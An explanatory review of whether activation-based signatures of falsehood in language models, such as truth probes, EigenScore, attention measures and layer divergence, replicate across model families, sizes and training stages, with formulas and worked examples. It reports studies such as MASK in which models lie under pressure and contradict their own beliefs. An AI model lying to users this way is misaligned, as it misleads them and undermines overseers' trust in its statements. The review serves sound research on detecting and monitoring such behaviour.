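# Do internal signatures of falsehood in language models replicate across model families, sizes and training stages?

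## What counts as an internal signature of falsehood, and what counts as replicating one

An internal signature of falsehood is a quantity computed from a language model's activations that differs between true and false text, or between right and wrong answers. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) describe small classifiers trained on a model's activations as a standard tool for monitoring models in real time. They also note that each new model needs its own classifier, and that nobody can predict how well it will perform. It therefore matters whether a signature found in one model reappears in the next. The answer depends on how one defines "signature", "falsehood" and "reappear".

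### Inside a language model

A language model takes text split into tokens (whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. The three models that Aiersilan (2026) examined in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* have 28 or 32 layers. After each layer, a token has a hidden state, which is a vector of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in those models, and the next layer adds to that vector.

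Two components, attention and a feed-forward block, add to each token's vector. Attention brings in information from other positions. For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then mixes in their content in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step in full. Researchers can also apply the same matrix to a middle layer to see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there, a technique called the logit lens.

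Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, producing a base model. Post-training then refines it, usually into an assistant, with example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning. Models still produce falsehoods after both stages. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

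Four kinds of signature recur in the literature. The first comes from a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a label such as true or false. The direction along which the probe separates the two is called a truth direction. The second is the entropy or spread of hidden states, measured with a fixed formula and without training, as *D-Score* (2026) does from a single pass through the model. The third is whether a token's attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens or scatters over many. The fourth is how much the layers disagree as they process a token. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) mentions one detector of this kind, the ICR Probe, which tracks how the updates to hidden states change from layer to layer.

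All of this work is post hoc. Researchers take text that has already been labelled true or false and search the activations for a quantity that follows the labels. They have many candidate quantities and few labelled items. Aiersilan used at most 400 items per dataset, with vectors of around 4,000 numbers at about 30 depths. When there are more numbers than items, a linear classifier can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on held-out items guards against this overfitting, but not against quirks that run through the whole dataset. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place probing part of the way along a spectrum from correlation to cause, because it locates information in a model without showing how the model's computations produce its behaviour.

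### AUROC

Most studies grade a signature by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn false item scores higher than a randomly drawn true one. Suppose a signature gives three false statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true statements 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a false statement with a true one. The false statements at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three true ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. That puts eight of the nine pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Wu and Wei report the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, here 0.11, and call it probe error.

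Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means true items systematically score higher than false ones. A signature with an AUROC of 0.89 on one model and 0.11 on another separates true from false equally well on both, but the first model's rule, "high means false", would be wrong most of the time on the second.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If we add 5 to all six numbers above, it stays at 0.89, but an alarm set to go off at 0.5 now goes off for every score. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a similar shift in the scores when it took a probe built from plain statements in raw text and applied it to text in a chat format. The probe still ranked true above false, with an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B. Because of the shift, the study relies on gaps between scores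 and disregards their absolute values.

### Three meanings of "false"

Studies of falsehood often don't distinguish between three cases: a statement given to the model is false, the model's own answer is wrong, or the model says something it does not believe.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) study only statements supplied to the model. They ran sentences such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" through models of the LLaMA-2 family and recorded the hidden states. They labelled each sentence by whether it is actually true and did not ask the model to judge it. They did not study question answering, deception or obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly. They also chose statements that the models could very likely identify as true or false, which keeps the experiment clean but makes "false" and "false as far as the model can tell" almost the same label. They acknowledge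 that such simple sentences also cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

In the Kalai birthday example, by contrast, the model wrote the falsehood itself and may never have learned the right date. If it didn't, its hidden states hold no stored fact that contradicts the wrong answer, and a signature could reflect uncertainty at most. A probe that works on the Baghdad example might therefore fail on this one.

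Mixing the two labels can make a signature look worse than it is. In Aiersilan's experiments, the benchmark supplies a right and a wrong answer to each prompt. The probes use hidden states from the supplied answer, whereas EigenScore, a measure of spread, uses ten new continuations that the model writes from the prompt alone. Both answers share a prompt, so their EigenScores can differ only through random sampling, and EigenScore's AUROC fell between 0.43 and 0.53. Aiersilan attributes this to the set-up rather than the method, which seems right, so the result should not be counted as a failed replication.

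To label a statement as one a model does not believe, researchers must first establish what the model does believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to say something untrue, then ask about the same matter three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and they measure accuracy separately, as the match between belief and fact. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the honesty figure may reflect how developers trained them more than their size. Still, a study that compares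 "falsehood" in small and large models without specifying whether it means false statements or statements the model disbelieves could be combining two opposite trends.

Even "lie" has no settled definition. Ren and colleagues require an intent to mislead and exclude obvious role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) include role-play when the model contradicts what the default assistant says when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies if it denies that the Earth is round. They include such cases because the user receives the same false content whether or not the model is playing a role. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats lies as a subset of untruths, on the grounds that a liar must know the correct answer. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a lie could be true if the model intends to mislead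 but is mistaken about the facts.

These distinctions also show up in the activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), whose main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four. They did poorly on lies that flatter the user and on true statements made when the user expected a falsehood.

### Grades of replication

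Whether a signature replicates also depends on what counts as the same component in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five possible criteria: the component does the same job, sits in the same place, appears at the same point in training, connects to other components in the same way, or occupies the same region of the model's internal space. Components can meet some of these criteria but not others. Trott followed attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in almost every run, but their location in the network varied a good deal more than their timing.

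For signatures of falsehood, five grades of replication cover most of what researchers have tried.

A refit is the easiest test of replication to pass. The researcher repeats the whole method on a new model, recording its hidden states and training a new probe on them. Wu and Wei did this for 20 base models in five families. Success shows that a classifier can recover the label from each model's activations, but not that the models share a truth direction. It is not obvious how to compare directions when one model's vectors have 3,584 numbers and another's have 4,096. The researcher can also choose the best layer separately for each model. On Aiersilan's natural-language benchmarks, the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen. As shares of depth, these ranges are about 41–56% and 68–89%, which do not overlap, although Aiersilan calls them a consistent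 band across families.

An untrained statistic can adapt less to a new model than a retrained probe can, because its formula stays fixed. To replicate, it must again be higher for false text (or again lower), and by a roughly similar margin. Retraining a probe hides a reversal of sign, because the new weights flip to match. With a fixed entropy formula, the reversal shows up as an AUROC on the wrong side of 0.5. Researchers still have some freedom, because they choose the layer.

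Transfer to new data means testing the same trained probe on the same model with different sentences. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then applied them to statements about what Spanish words mean. Accuracy exceeded 95% in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. Anything the probes had learned about number words could explain a high score on more number statements, but it would not help with Spanish vocabulary.

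Applying the same probe to a different model is an even more demanding test. A base model and its post-trained version have hidden states of the same length, so the probe can be applied to both. For unrelated models, the researcher must first fit a map from one set of hidden states to the other, and a success may then be partly due to the map. A success that isn't due to the map would be evidence for what Barez and colleagues call strong universality, the idea that separately trained models converge on the same internal representations. They find less support for this than for the weaker idea that models converge on similar computations.

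Editing the signature tests whether the model uses it. If a model relies on a direction to represent truth, adding that direction to the hidden states of a false statement should make the model label the statement true. Marks and Tegmark scored such edits on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. They derived two directions from the same sentences about cities, one by logistic regression and one by subtracting the average false hidden state from the average true one. The two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but when used to edit the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of averages scored 0.77.

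The grades are ordered from weak to strong by how much a success would establish, but passing a harder one does not guarantee passing the easier ones. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. On some datasets, this direction separated true from false statements worse than chance. Editing along it still scored 0.70, perhaps because the true sentences among the Spanish statements are also the probable ones. Barez and colleagues recommend testing stability and causal validity separately, and cases like this support that advice.

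### Why there is no single replication rate

How often a signature replicates depends on the grade, partly because the grades measure different things. Refits and untrained statistics are counted by model, and transfer to new data is counted by pairs of training and test datasets. Editing is measured by the size of its effect for each direction and model. A count can mislead even within one grade. Aiersilan tested three models on four datasets, and the refitted linear probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 in all twelve combinations. Attention entropy, an untrained statistic, exceeded 0.8 in three, all on HaluEval-QA, the only one of the four datasets that gives the model a passage of evidence with the question. That result could be reported as three models out of three or as one dataset out of four.

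Replication results are easier to interpret when a study changes one thing at a time. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a reproduction study of how models handle facts and counterfactuals, first tested the original findings and then varied the model, prompt structure and subject matter in separate extensions. Studies of falsehood signatures often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure to replicate.

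Trott points out that the field has no agreed definition of a representative sample of language models, so it is unclear what population a replication rate would describe. Outside researchers can compute hidden states only for models with published weights, which biases the selection. Seven of Wu and Wei's 20 models are different sizes of a single release, Qwen2.5, so they count as seven data points for a claim about size but only one for a claim about model families.

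## How the signatures are computed and what the first studies found

Between December 2022 and December 2024, researchers proposed most of the signatures that later studies have tried to reproduce. Each proposal included a formula and usually a reason to expect the quantity to vary with error. The reason matters for replication because it implies whether the signature should be higher or lower for false text. In some cases, researchers made no such prediction and only recorded the direction they observed.

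### Trained probes

The simplest probe is logistic regression on the hidden states of one layer. It multiplies every number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The list of weights, w, then serves as the truth direction.

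This recipe needs labels, and people can't label statements that they are unable to check. With that problem in mind, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on a point of logic: "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question. They wrote out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded the hidden state at the end of each version. From each "Yes" hidden state they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" ones, and they did the same for "No", to remove whatever the answer word itself contributes. They then trained a linear probe to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the questions:

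loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises a pair of probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could achieve zero loss by answering 0.5 to everything. If a probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that answers 0.5 twice. But a probe that gave 0.1 and 0.8 would have a loss of only 0.02, even if "yes" was the right answer. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe with each end treated as "true" and kept the higher accuracy.

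The study tested six models on ten datasets but left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten. Across the other five models, contrast-consistent search had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Taking the answer from the model's output, with an adjustment for models that favour one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search ranged from 61.7% on GPT-J to 82.1% on UnifiedQA. On RoBERTa, it was slightly less accurate than the model's own output.

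A few months later, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggested that a model trained only to predict text might keep track of truth because whether a sentence is true helps predict the next one. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to correct the misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to the other planets.

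Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. They trained it on true and false statements about five of six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts) and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7B (layer 20 of 32) and 83% on Llama-2-7B (layer 16), compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied a good deal by topic. On Llama-2-7B it was 92% for cities but only 69% for chemical elements, perhaps because the training text covers cities more.

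Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT-6.7B write 245 statements, which three people fact-checked. Layer 20, the best layer for supplied statements, ranked fourth of the five layers on these, with an AUROC of 0.72. Layer 28 ranked first with 0.76. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the change. Later work often cites their method but uses a simpler classifier, so a "replication" may not use the same probe. Aiersilan, for instance, tested both a purely linear version and a network with two hidden layers.

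Some evidence now supports the idea that tracking truth helps a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later in training, it began to separate true statements from false ones along a line, and its predictions improved. This shows one way a truth direction can form. If real models acquire theirs the same way, the direction should depend on how true and false statements cluster in the pretraining text, which may differ between developers.

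Marks and Tegmark knew that earlier probes had failed on sentences containing "not". They first looked for which hidden states to study. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the claim was true. Then they replaced the model's hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Some of the swaps that shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE" were at the claim's last word and full stop. For this model, they took their data from the full stop at layer 15.

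Their truth direction, the average true hidden state minus the average false one, needs no fitting at all:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from logistic regression. Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers. Being true adds 1 to the first number, and being false subtracts 1. Suppose also that being about Europe adds 2 to both numbers, and being about anywhere else subtracts 2 from both. The four kinds of statement then have these hidden states:

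| | About Europe | About elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), which is the direction we built in for truth. It is a mediocre classifier, though. It scores statements by their first number alone, so the true statement about elsewhere (−1) ranks below the false one about Europe (1). One of the four true-false pairs is therefore in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression instead finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first. Every true statement then scores 1 and every false one −1, for an AUROC of 1. This direction cancels out geography, but it is no longer the one we built in for truth.

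The ranking reverses when the directions are used to edit hidden states. Adding θ to the false European statement turns (1, 2) into (3, 2), which is exactly the hidden state of a true European statement. Adding (1, −1), which changes the logistic regression score by the same amount as θ, gives (2, 1), which isn't the hidden state of any real statement. This could be why the two directions classified Spanish vocabulary about equally well in LLaMA-2-13B but had such different effects when Marks and Tegmark edited hidden states along them.

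For new statements from the dataset that supplied the averages, they used a corrected version of the probe:

p(true) = σ(θᵀ C⁻¹ h)

Here C is the covariance matrix, which measures how statements vary around the average of their own class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which statements vary regardless of whether they are true, such as geography. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, this gives the same direction as logistic regression.

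The study used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The uncorrected probe generalised worse than the other probes on the smallest model and about as well on the other two. Size also affected the geometry. In the 13B model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe trained on one set would label true statements in the other as false and false ones as true. In the 70B model, the two directions aligned.

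### Spread of hidden states

Measures of spread started from a different idea, that a model which knows an answer will keep giving it, while one that doesn't will give a different answer each time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed to measure this variety in the hidden states rather than the wording. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. EigenScore summarises how those K = 10 vectors vary together:

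EigenScore = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = (log λ₁ + … + log λ_K) / K

C is now the ten-by-ten covariance matrix of the answers. The λs are the eigenvalues of C + αI, which measure the variation along each of ten independent directions. Adding α = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite when an eigenvalue of C is zero. If all ten answers had the same hidden state, nine of the eigenvalues would equal 0.001, each with a logarithm of −6.9, and the score would be very low. The score is higher when the hidden states point in many directions. A high EigenScore should therefore indicate a hallucination, the field's usual word for false or unsupported output.

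EigenScore had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.84 on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, tested with four question-answering datasets. It beat the alternatives on three of the datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer) did better on all three models.

These figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. Chen and colleagues marked answers automatically by their similarity to a reference answer. On LLaMA-7B and the CoQA dataset, lowering the word-overlap score required for a correct answer from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced EigenScore's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.76, with the same model, questions and answers. A later study that used a different threshold could easily differ from the original figure by that much, even if the signature were unchanged.

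EigenScore also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Chen and colleagues suspected that extreme activations make models overconfident, so they clipped the top and bottom 0.2% of activations while generating the answers. That improved the AUROC by about one point.

Sampling ten answers is slow, and it yields a score for the question rather than for any one answer. In 2024, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, adapted the idea to a single text. They ran the prompt and answer through the model once and placed the hidden states of all m tokens side by side in a matrix H. Their hidden score is

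hidden score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m)(log s₁ + … + log s_m)

where the s values are the singular values of H, which measure how far the tokens extend along each direction. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) explains the score as the logarithm of a volume: the more directions the tokens spread out in, the larger the box they span. Computing it took 2.7 seconds per example, against 98 for EigenScore.

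The reasoning behind the hidden score is looser than that behind EigenScore. Sriramanan and colleagues argued that models often produce the truth in some of their samples, so their internal states must be sensitive to falsehood. That doesn't imply that a false text should take up more volume than a true one. The first results were also weak. On FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages in which people had marked the errors, the hidden score's AUROC was 0.58 for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B and 0.57 for Llama-3-8B. On passages with artificially inserted errors, it was 0.51 for Llama-2.

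In a further test, on summaries of news articles, Llama-2-7B's hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.54 for its own summaries and 0.62 for GPT-4's. A signature of the model's own confusion should instead work better on the model's own mistakes. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain, however, because the accuracies reported with it are all multiples of 1/54, which suggests a sample of 54 summaries.

Matrix entropy is a related measure that ignores volume and looks only at how evenly the variation is distributed. Take the eigenvalues of HᵀH and divide each by their total, so that the shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. Then

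matrix entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If two directions each have half the variation, the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms), the maximum for two directions. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits, because most of the variation lies along one line. Doubling every hidden state leaves the shares and the entropy unchanged but raises the hidden score by 1.39 (using natural logarithms). The two measures can therefore rank two texts differently by how spread out they are. According to *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, researchers had used matrix entropy to study how much information hidden states hold, but not specifically to detect hallucinations. So matrix entropy has no original detection result to replicate.

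Semantic entropy applies the same formula to meanings. A researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers. If nine out of ten answers agree, the result is again 0.47 bits. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a logistic regression on hidden states to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. Once trained, the probe needs a single pass through the model instead of several sampled answers.

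This makes it a trained probe, but its labels come from disagreement among the model's own answers, so nobody has to know the right answer. Like EigenScore, it misses consistent errors. Some of the study's experiments read the hidden state just before the model starts to answer. There is no statement yet to be true or false at that point, so a signal there reflects the question and how well the model can handle it.

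### Attention

Earlier research on how models recall facts suggested that feed-forward blocks retrieve a fact at the words naming its subject, and that attention then carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, asked what happens when the answer comes out wrong. They treated each question as a set of constraints. In a question about the year in which the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born, the player's name is the constraint. For every attention head, they recorded the weight that the last token of the prompt places on the constraint, taking the largest value if the name has several tokens. Their SAT Probe is a logistic regression on these weights:

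p(correct) = σ(w · A + b)

where A lists one attention weight for each head in each layer.

In tests of Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on more than 40,000 prompts, stronger attention to the constraint was associated with correct answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite result would have seemed just as plausible beforehand. The probe predicted errors about as well as the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and combining the two usually worked best.

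The same attention weights also predicted how well known a basketball player was, measured by the number of links on the player's Wikidata page, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. Models make fewer mistakes about famous people, so the signature may largely track how familiar a name is. If so, it would still be a useful warning of mistakes, but it would miss a common misconception about a famous person.

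When the prompt supplies the facts, as in summarising an article, a model can go wrong by drifting away from its source. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured this with a ratio for each attention head:

lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

A(context) is the average attention a head gives each token of the supplied text, and A(new) is the average it gives each token the model has written so far. Suppose a head places 0.6 of its attention on a 100-token article and 0.4 on the 20 tokens of the summary so far. The averages are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.02) = 0.23, even though most of the attention goes to the article. Low ratios were expected to accompany invented details, but the detector is a logistic regression on the ratios of all 1,024 heads, so it can give any head a positive or a negative weight.

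Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write summaries and answers, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. When they trained and tested their attention detector on the same task, its AUROC was 0.91 for question answering and 0.89 for summaries. It fell to 0.85 from question answering to summaries, and to 0.82 in the other direction. An ordinary probe on the hidden states of layer 28 did about as well on these pre-marked passages, with 0.84 and 0.85. The difference was larger when they split the text into eight-token chunks without knowing where the errors began, as a live monitor would have to. On a new task, the attention detector then scored 0.66 and the hidden-state probe 0.58 to 0.59, too low for either to be much use as an alarm.

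The remaining two attention measures involve no training. Attention entropy applies the entropy formula to the weights a₁, a₂ and so on that a token places on itself and the tokens before it:

attention entropy = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + …)

Aiersilan computed attention entropy for the last token of the answer, at the first, middle and last layers, and averaged it over heads. The reasoning was that scattered attention means the model has found no clear evidence. Equal attention to four tokens gives 2 bits, while attention of 0.97 to one token and 0.01 to each of the other three gives 0.24 bits. Equal attention to eight tokens gives 3 bits, so the maximum rises with the length of the text. If false answers in a dataset tend to be longer than true ones, this measure can pick up that difference.

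Sriramanan and colleagues proposed a score based on how strongly each token attends to itself. Tokens can only attend backwards, so the table of attention weights is triangular and its determinant is simply the product of the weights on the diagonal. For each head,

attention score = (1/m)(log a₁₁ + log a₂₂ + … + log a_mm)

where a₂₂ is the weight that the second token places on itself. The first token has nothing else to attend to, so its weight is always 1. If the next two tokens have self-weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the score is (0 − 0.69 − 1.39)/3 = −0.69.

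On FAVA-Annotation, this was the best of their measures by a wide margin, with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama-2-7B, 0.72 for Vicuna-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3-8B. These figures come from different layers (21, 19 and 23), and the results varied widely from one layer to the next. On the news summaries, where Llama-2-7B was tested on its own writing, the AUROC was only 0.54.

They took a high score as the sign of hallucination, but had no argument for why false text should make tokens attend to themselves more. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) computes the same quantity but interprets it the opposite way. It takes strong self-attention to suggest that the model is building coherently on its earlier reasoning, and weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. Because these interpretations conflict, a result in either direction could be counted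 as a replication.

### Disagreement between layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used the logit lens to follow a prediction as it forms. With φ for the model's final prediction step and h⁽ʲ⁾ for the hidden state after layer j, the prediction at that layer is

qⱼ = softmax(φ(h⁽ʲ⁾))

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They compared qⱼ with the final prediction q_N using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they move apart. It measures how far each prediction lies from the average of the two, m = (q_N + qⱼ)/2:

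JSD(q_N, qⱼ) = ½ KL(q_N, m) + ½ KL(qⱼ, m)

where KL(p, m) adds up p log(p/m) over all the possible next words.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer from the earliest layers on, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability only in the higher layers. If an early layer gives Seattle 0.9 and Olympia 0.1, and the last layer gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is 0.09 bits.

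In LLaMA-7B, they observed that the divergence from the last layer stayed high until late in the network when the next word was a name or a date. For words like "was" and "the", or words copied from the question, it dropped to almost nothing by the middle layers. They concluded that the upper layers add factual knowledge, and designed a way of generating text that exaggerates this contribution. At each step, the method picks the layer M, within a preset range, that diverges most from the last one, and rescores each candidate word x:

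score(x) = log [q_N(x) / q_M(x)]

The method excludes words whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top word's. In the example, Seattle's ratio is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and Olympia's is 0.4/0.1 = 4. Converted back to probabilities, these become 0.14 and 0.86, so the model now answers correctly.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in LLaMA models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Chuang and colleagues also report gains for MPT-7B, a model from another family, but none for GPT-2, which they attribute to its much smaller size. The best layers to contrast with the last one were in the upper part of the network for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and near the bottom for long passages and reasoning problems.

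None of this tests whether high divergence marks a false answer. The observation about names and dates concerns words that require knowledge, and in the paper's worked example the model gets its facts right (Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986). A late change of prediction could mean that the model has retrieved the right answer, or that its prediction is still unsettled. Researchers who later used layer disagreement to detect errors were testing a new claim, and *DoLa* did not predict whether disagreement would be higher or lower for false answers.

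### The models behind the first reports

The table lists the models used in the first report on each signature. It omits matrix entropy and attention entropy because neither was introduced in a detection study of its own.

| Signature | First report | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Burns and colleagues | RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA, T0 |
| Neural-network probe | Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B |
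| Layer divergence (for generating text) | Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B; MPT-7B and GPT-2 in side experiments |
| Attention to constraints | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B |
| Difference of means | Marks and Tegmark | Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B |
| EigenScore | Chen and colleagues | LLaMA 7B and 13B, OPT-6.7B |
| Lookback ratio | Chuang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a carry-over test on the 13B version |
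| Hidden score and attention score | Sriramanan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B |

Burns and colleagues tested the most varied set of models, but only GPT-J among them is built like today's chat models, which generate text from left to right with a single stack of layers. UnifiedQA and T0 are both fine-tuned versions of T5. The other seven reports all relied on Llama models, including Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned Llama. The only other models they tested were OPT-6.7B, MPT-7B and GPT-2. Several reports compared sizes within a family, but together the reports offer very little evidence about whether a signature would appear in a model from a different developer, with different pretraining text.

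## Refitting truth probes on many models: the effect of size and family

The first reports relied heavily on Llama, so an obvious next step was to train the same kinds of probe on other models. A successful refit shows that truth is readable in the new model, but not that the two models share a truth direction.

Refits are better suited to testing whether truth is easier to read in larger models, or in some families than in others.

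### How probe error falls with size

Wu and Wei tested truth probes on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their statements come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, and cover 37 relations, such as birthplace, spouse and political party. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the version with "United States Marine Corps" is false. Every wrong answer is correct for somebody else, which makes it hard for a probe to succeed by learning which answers sound false. Wu and Wei also kept whole relations out of the training data and tested the probes on those.

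One known flaw in the test set is that some statements can be guessed without knowing the facts. For example, a reader can guess that "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" is true without knowing who he is. A classifier given only one statement at a time reaches an AUROC of 0.85 for given names and 0.61 for one other relation. The test set is the same for every model, so this flaw probably affects the level of error more than the trend.

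Two kinds of probe were trained on between 32 and one million labels. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on activations from one layer at one token. CC++ uses activations from every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

With CC++ and a million labels, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a power law:

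E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, and no model is more than 0.012 away from the curve.

With fewer labels the error is higher. It starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards E(N) as the number of labels D grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The last fraction is the part of the distance from guessing to E(N) that the probe has yet to cover, and B is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. Take the 7B model, which actually has 7.62 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels:

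- E(N) = 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) = 0.096
- D√N = 10,000 × 2.76 = 27,600
- B / (B + D√N) = 3,400 / 31,000 = 0.11
- E(N, D) = 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11 = 0.14

The real error was somewhat higher, between 0.15 and 0.20, because this model needed about 16,000 labels to reach 0.15. It never reached 0.10, even with a million labels. Across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and number of labels, the formula is typically off by 0.03 and at most by 0.115, so it is a rough guide.

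The trend with size is more reliable. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, then used it to predict the errors of the 32B and 72B models on several tasks. Its predictions were within 0.02 of the actual error in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for predictions that assumed no improvement beyond 3B.

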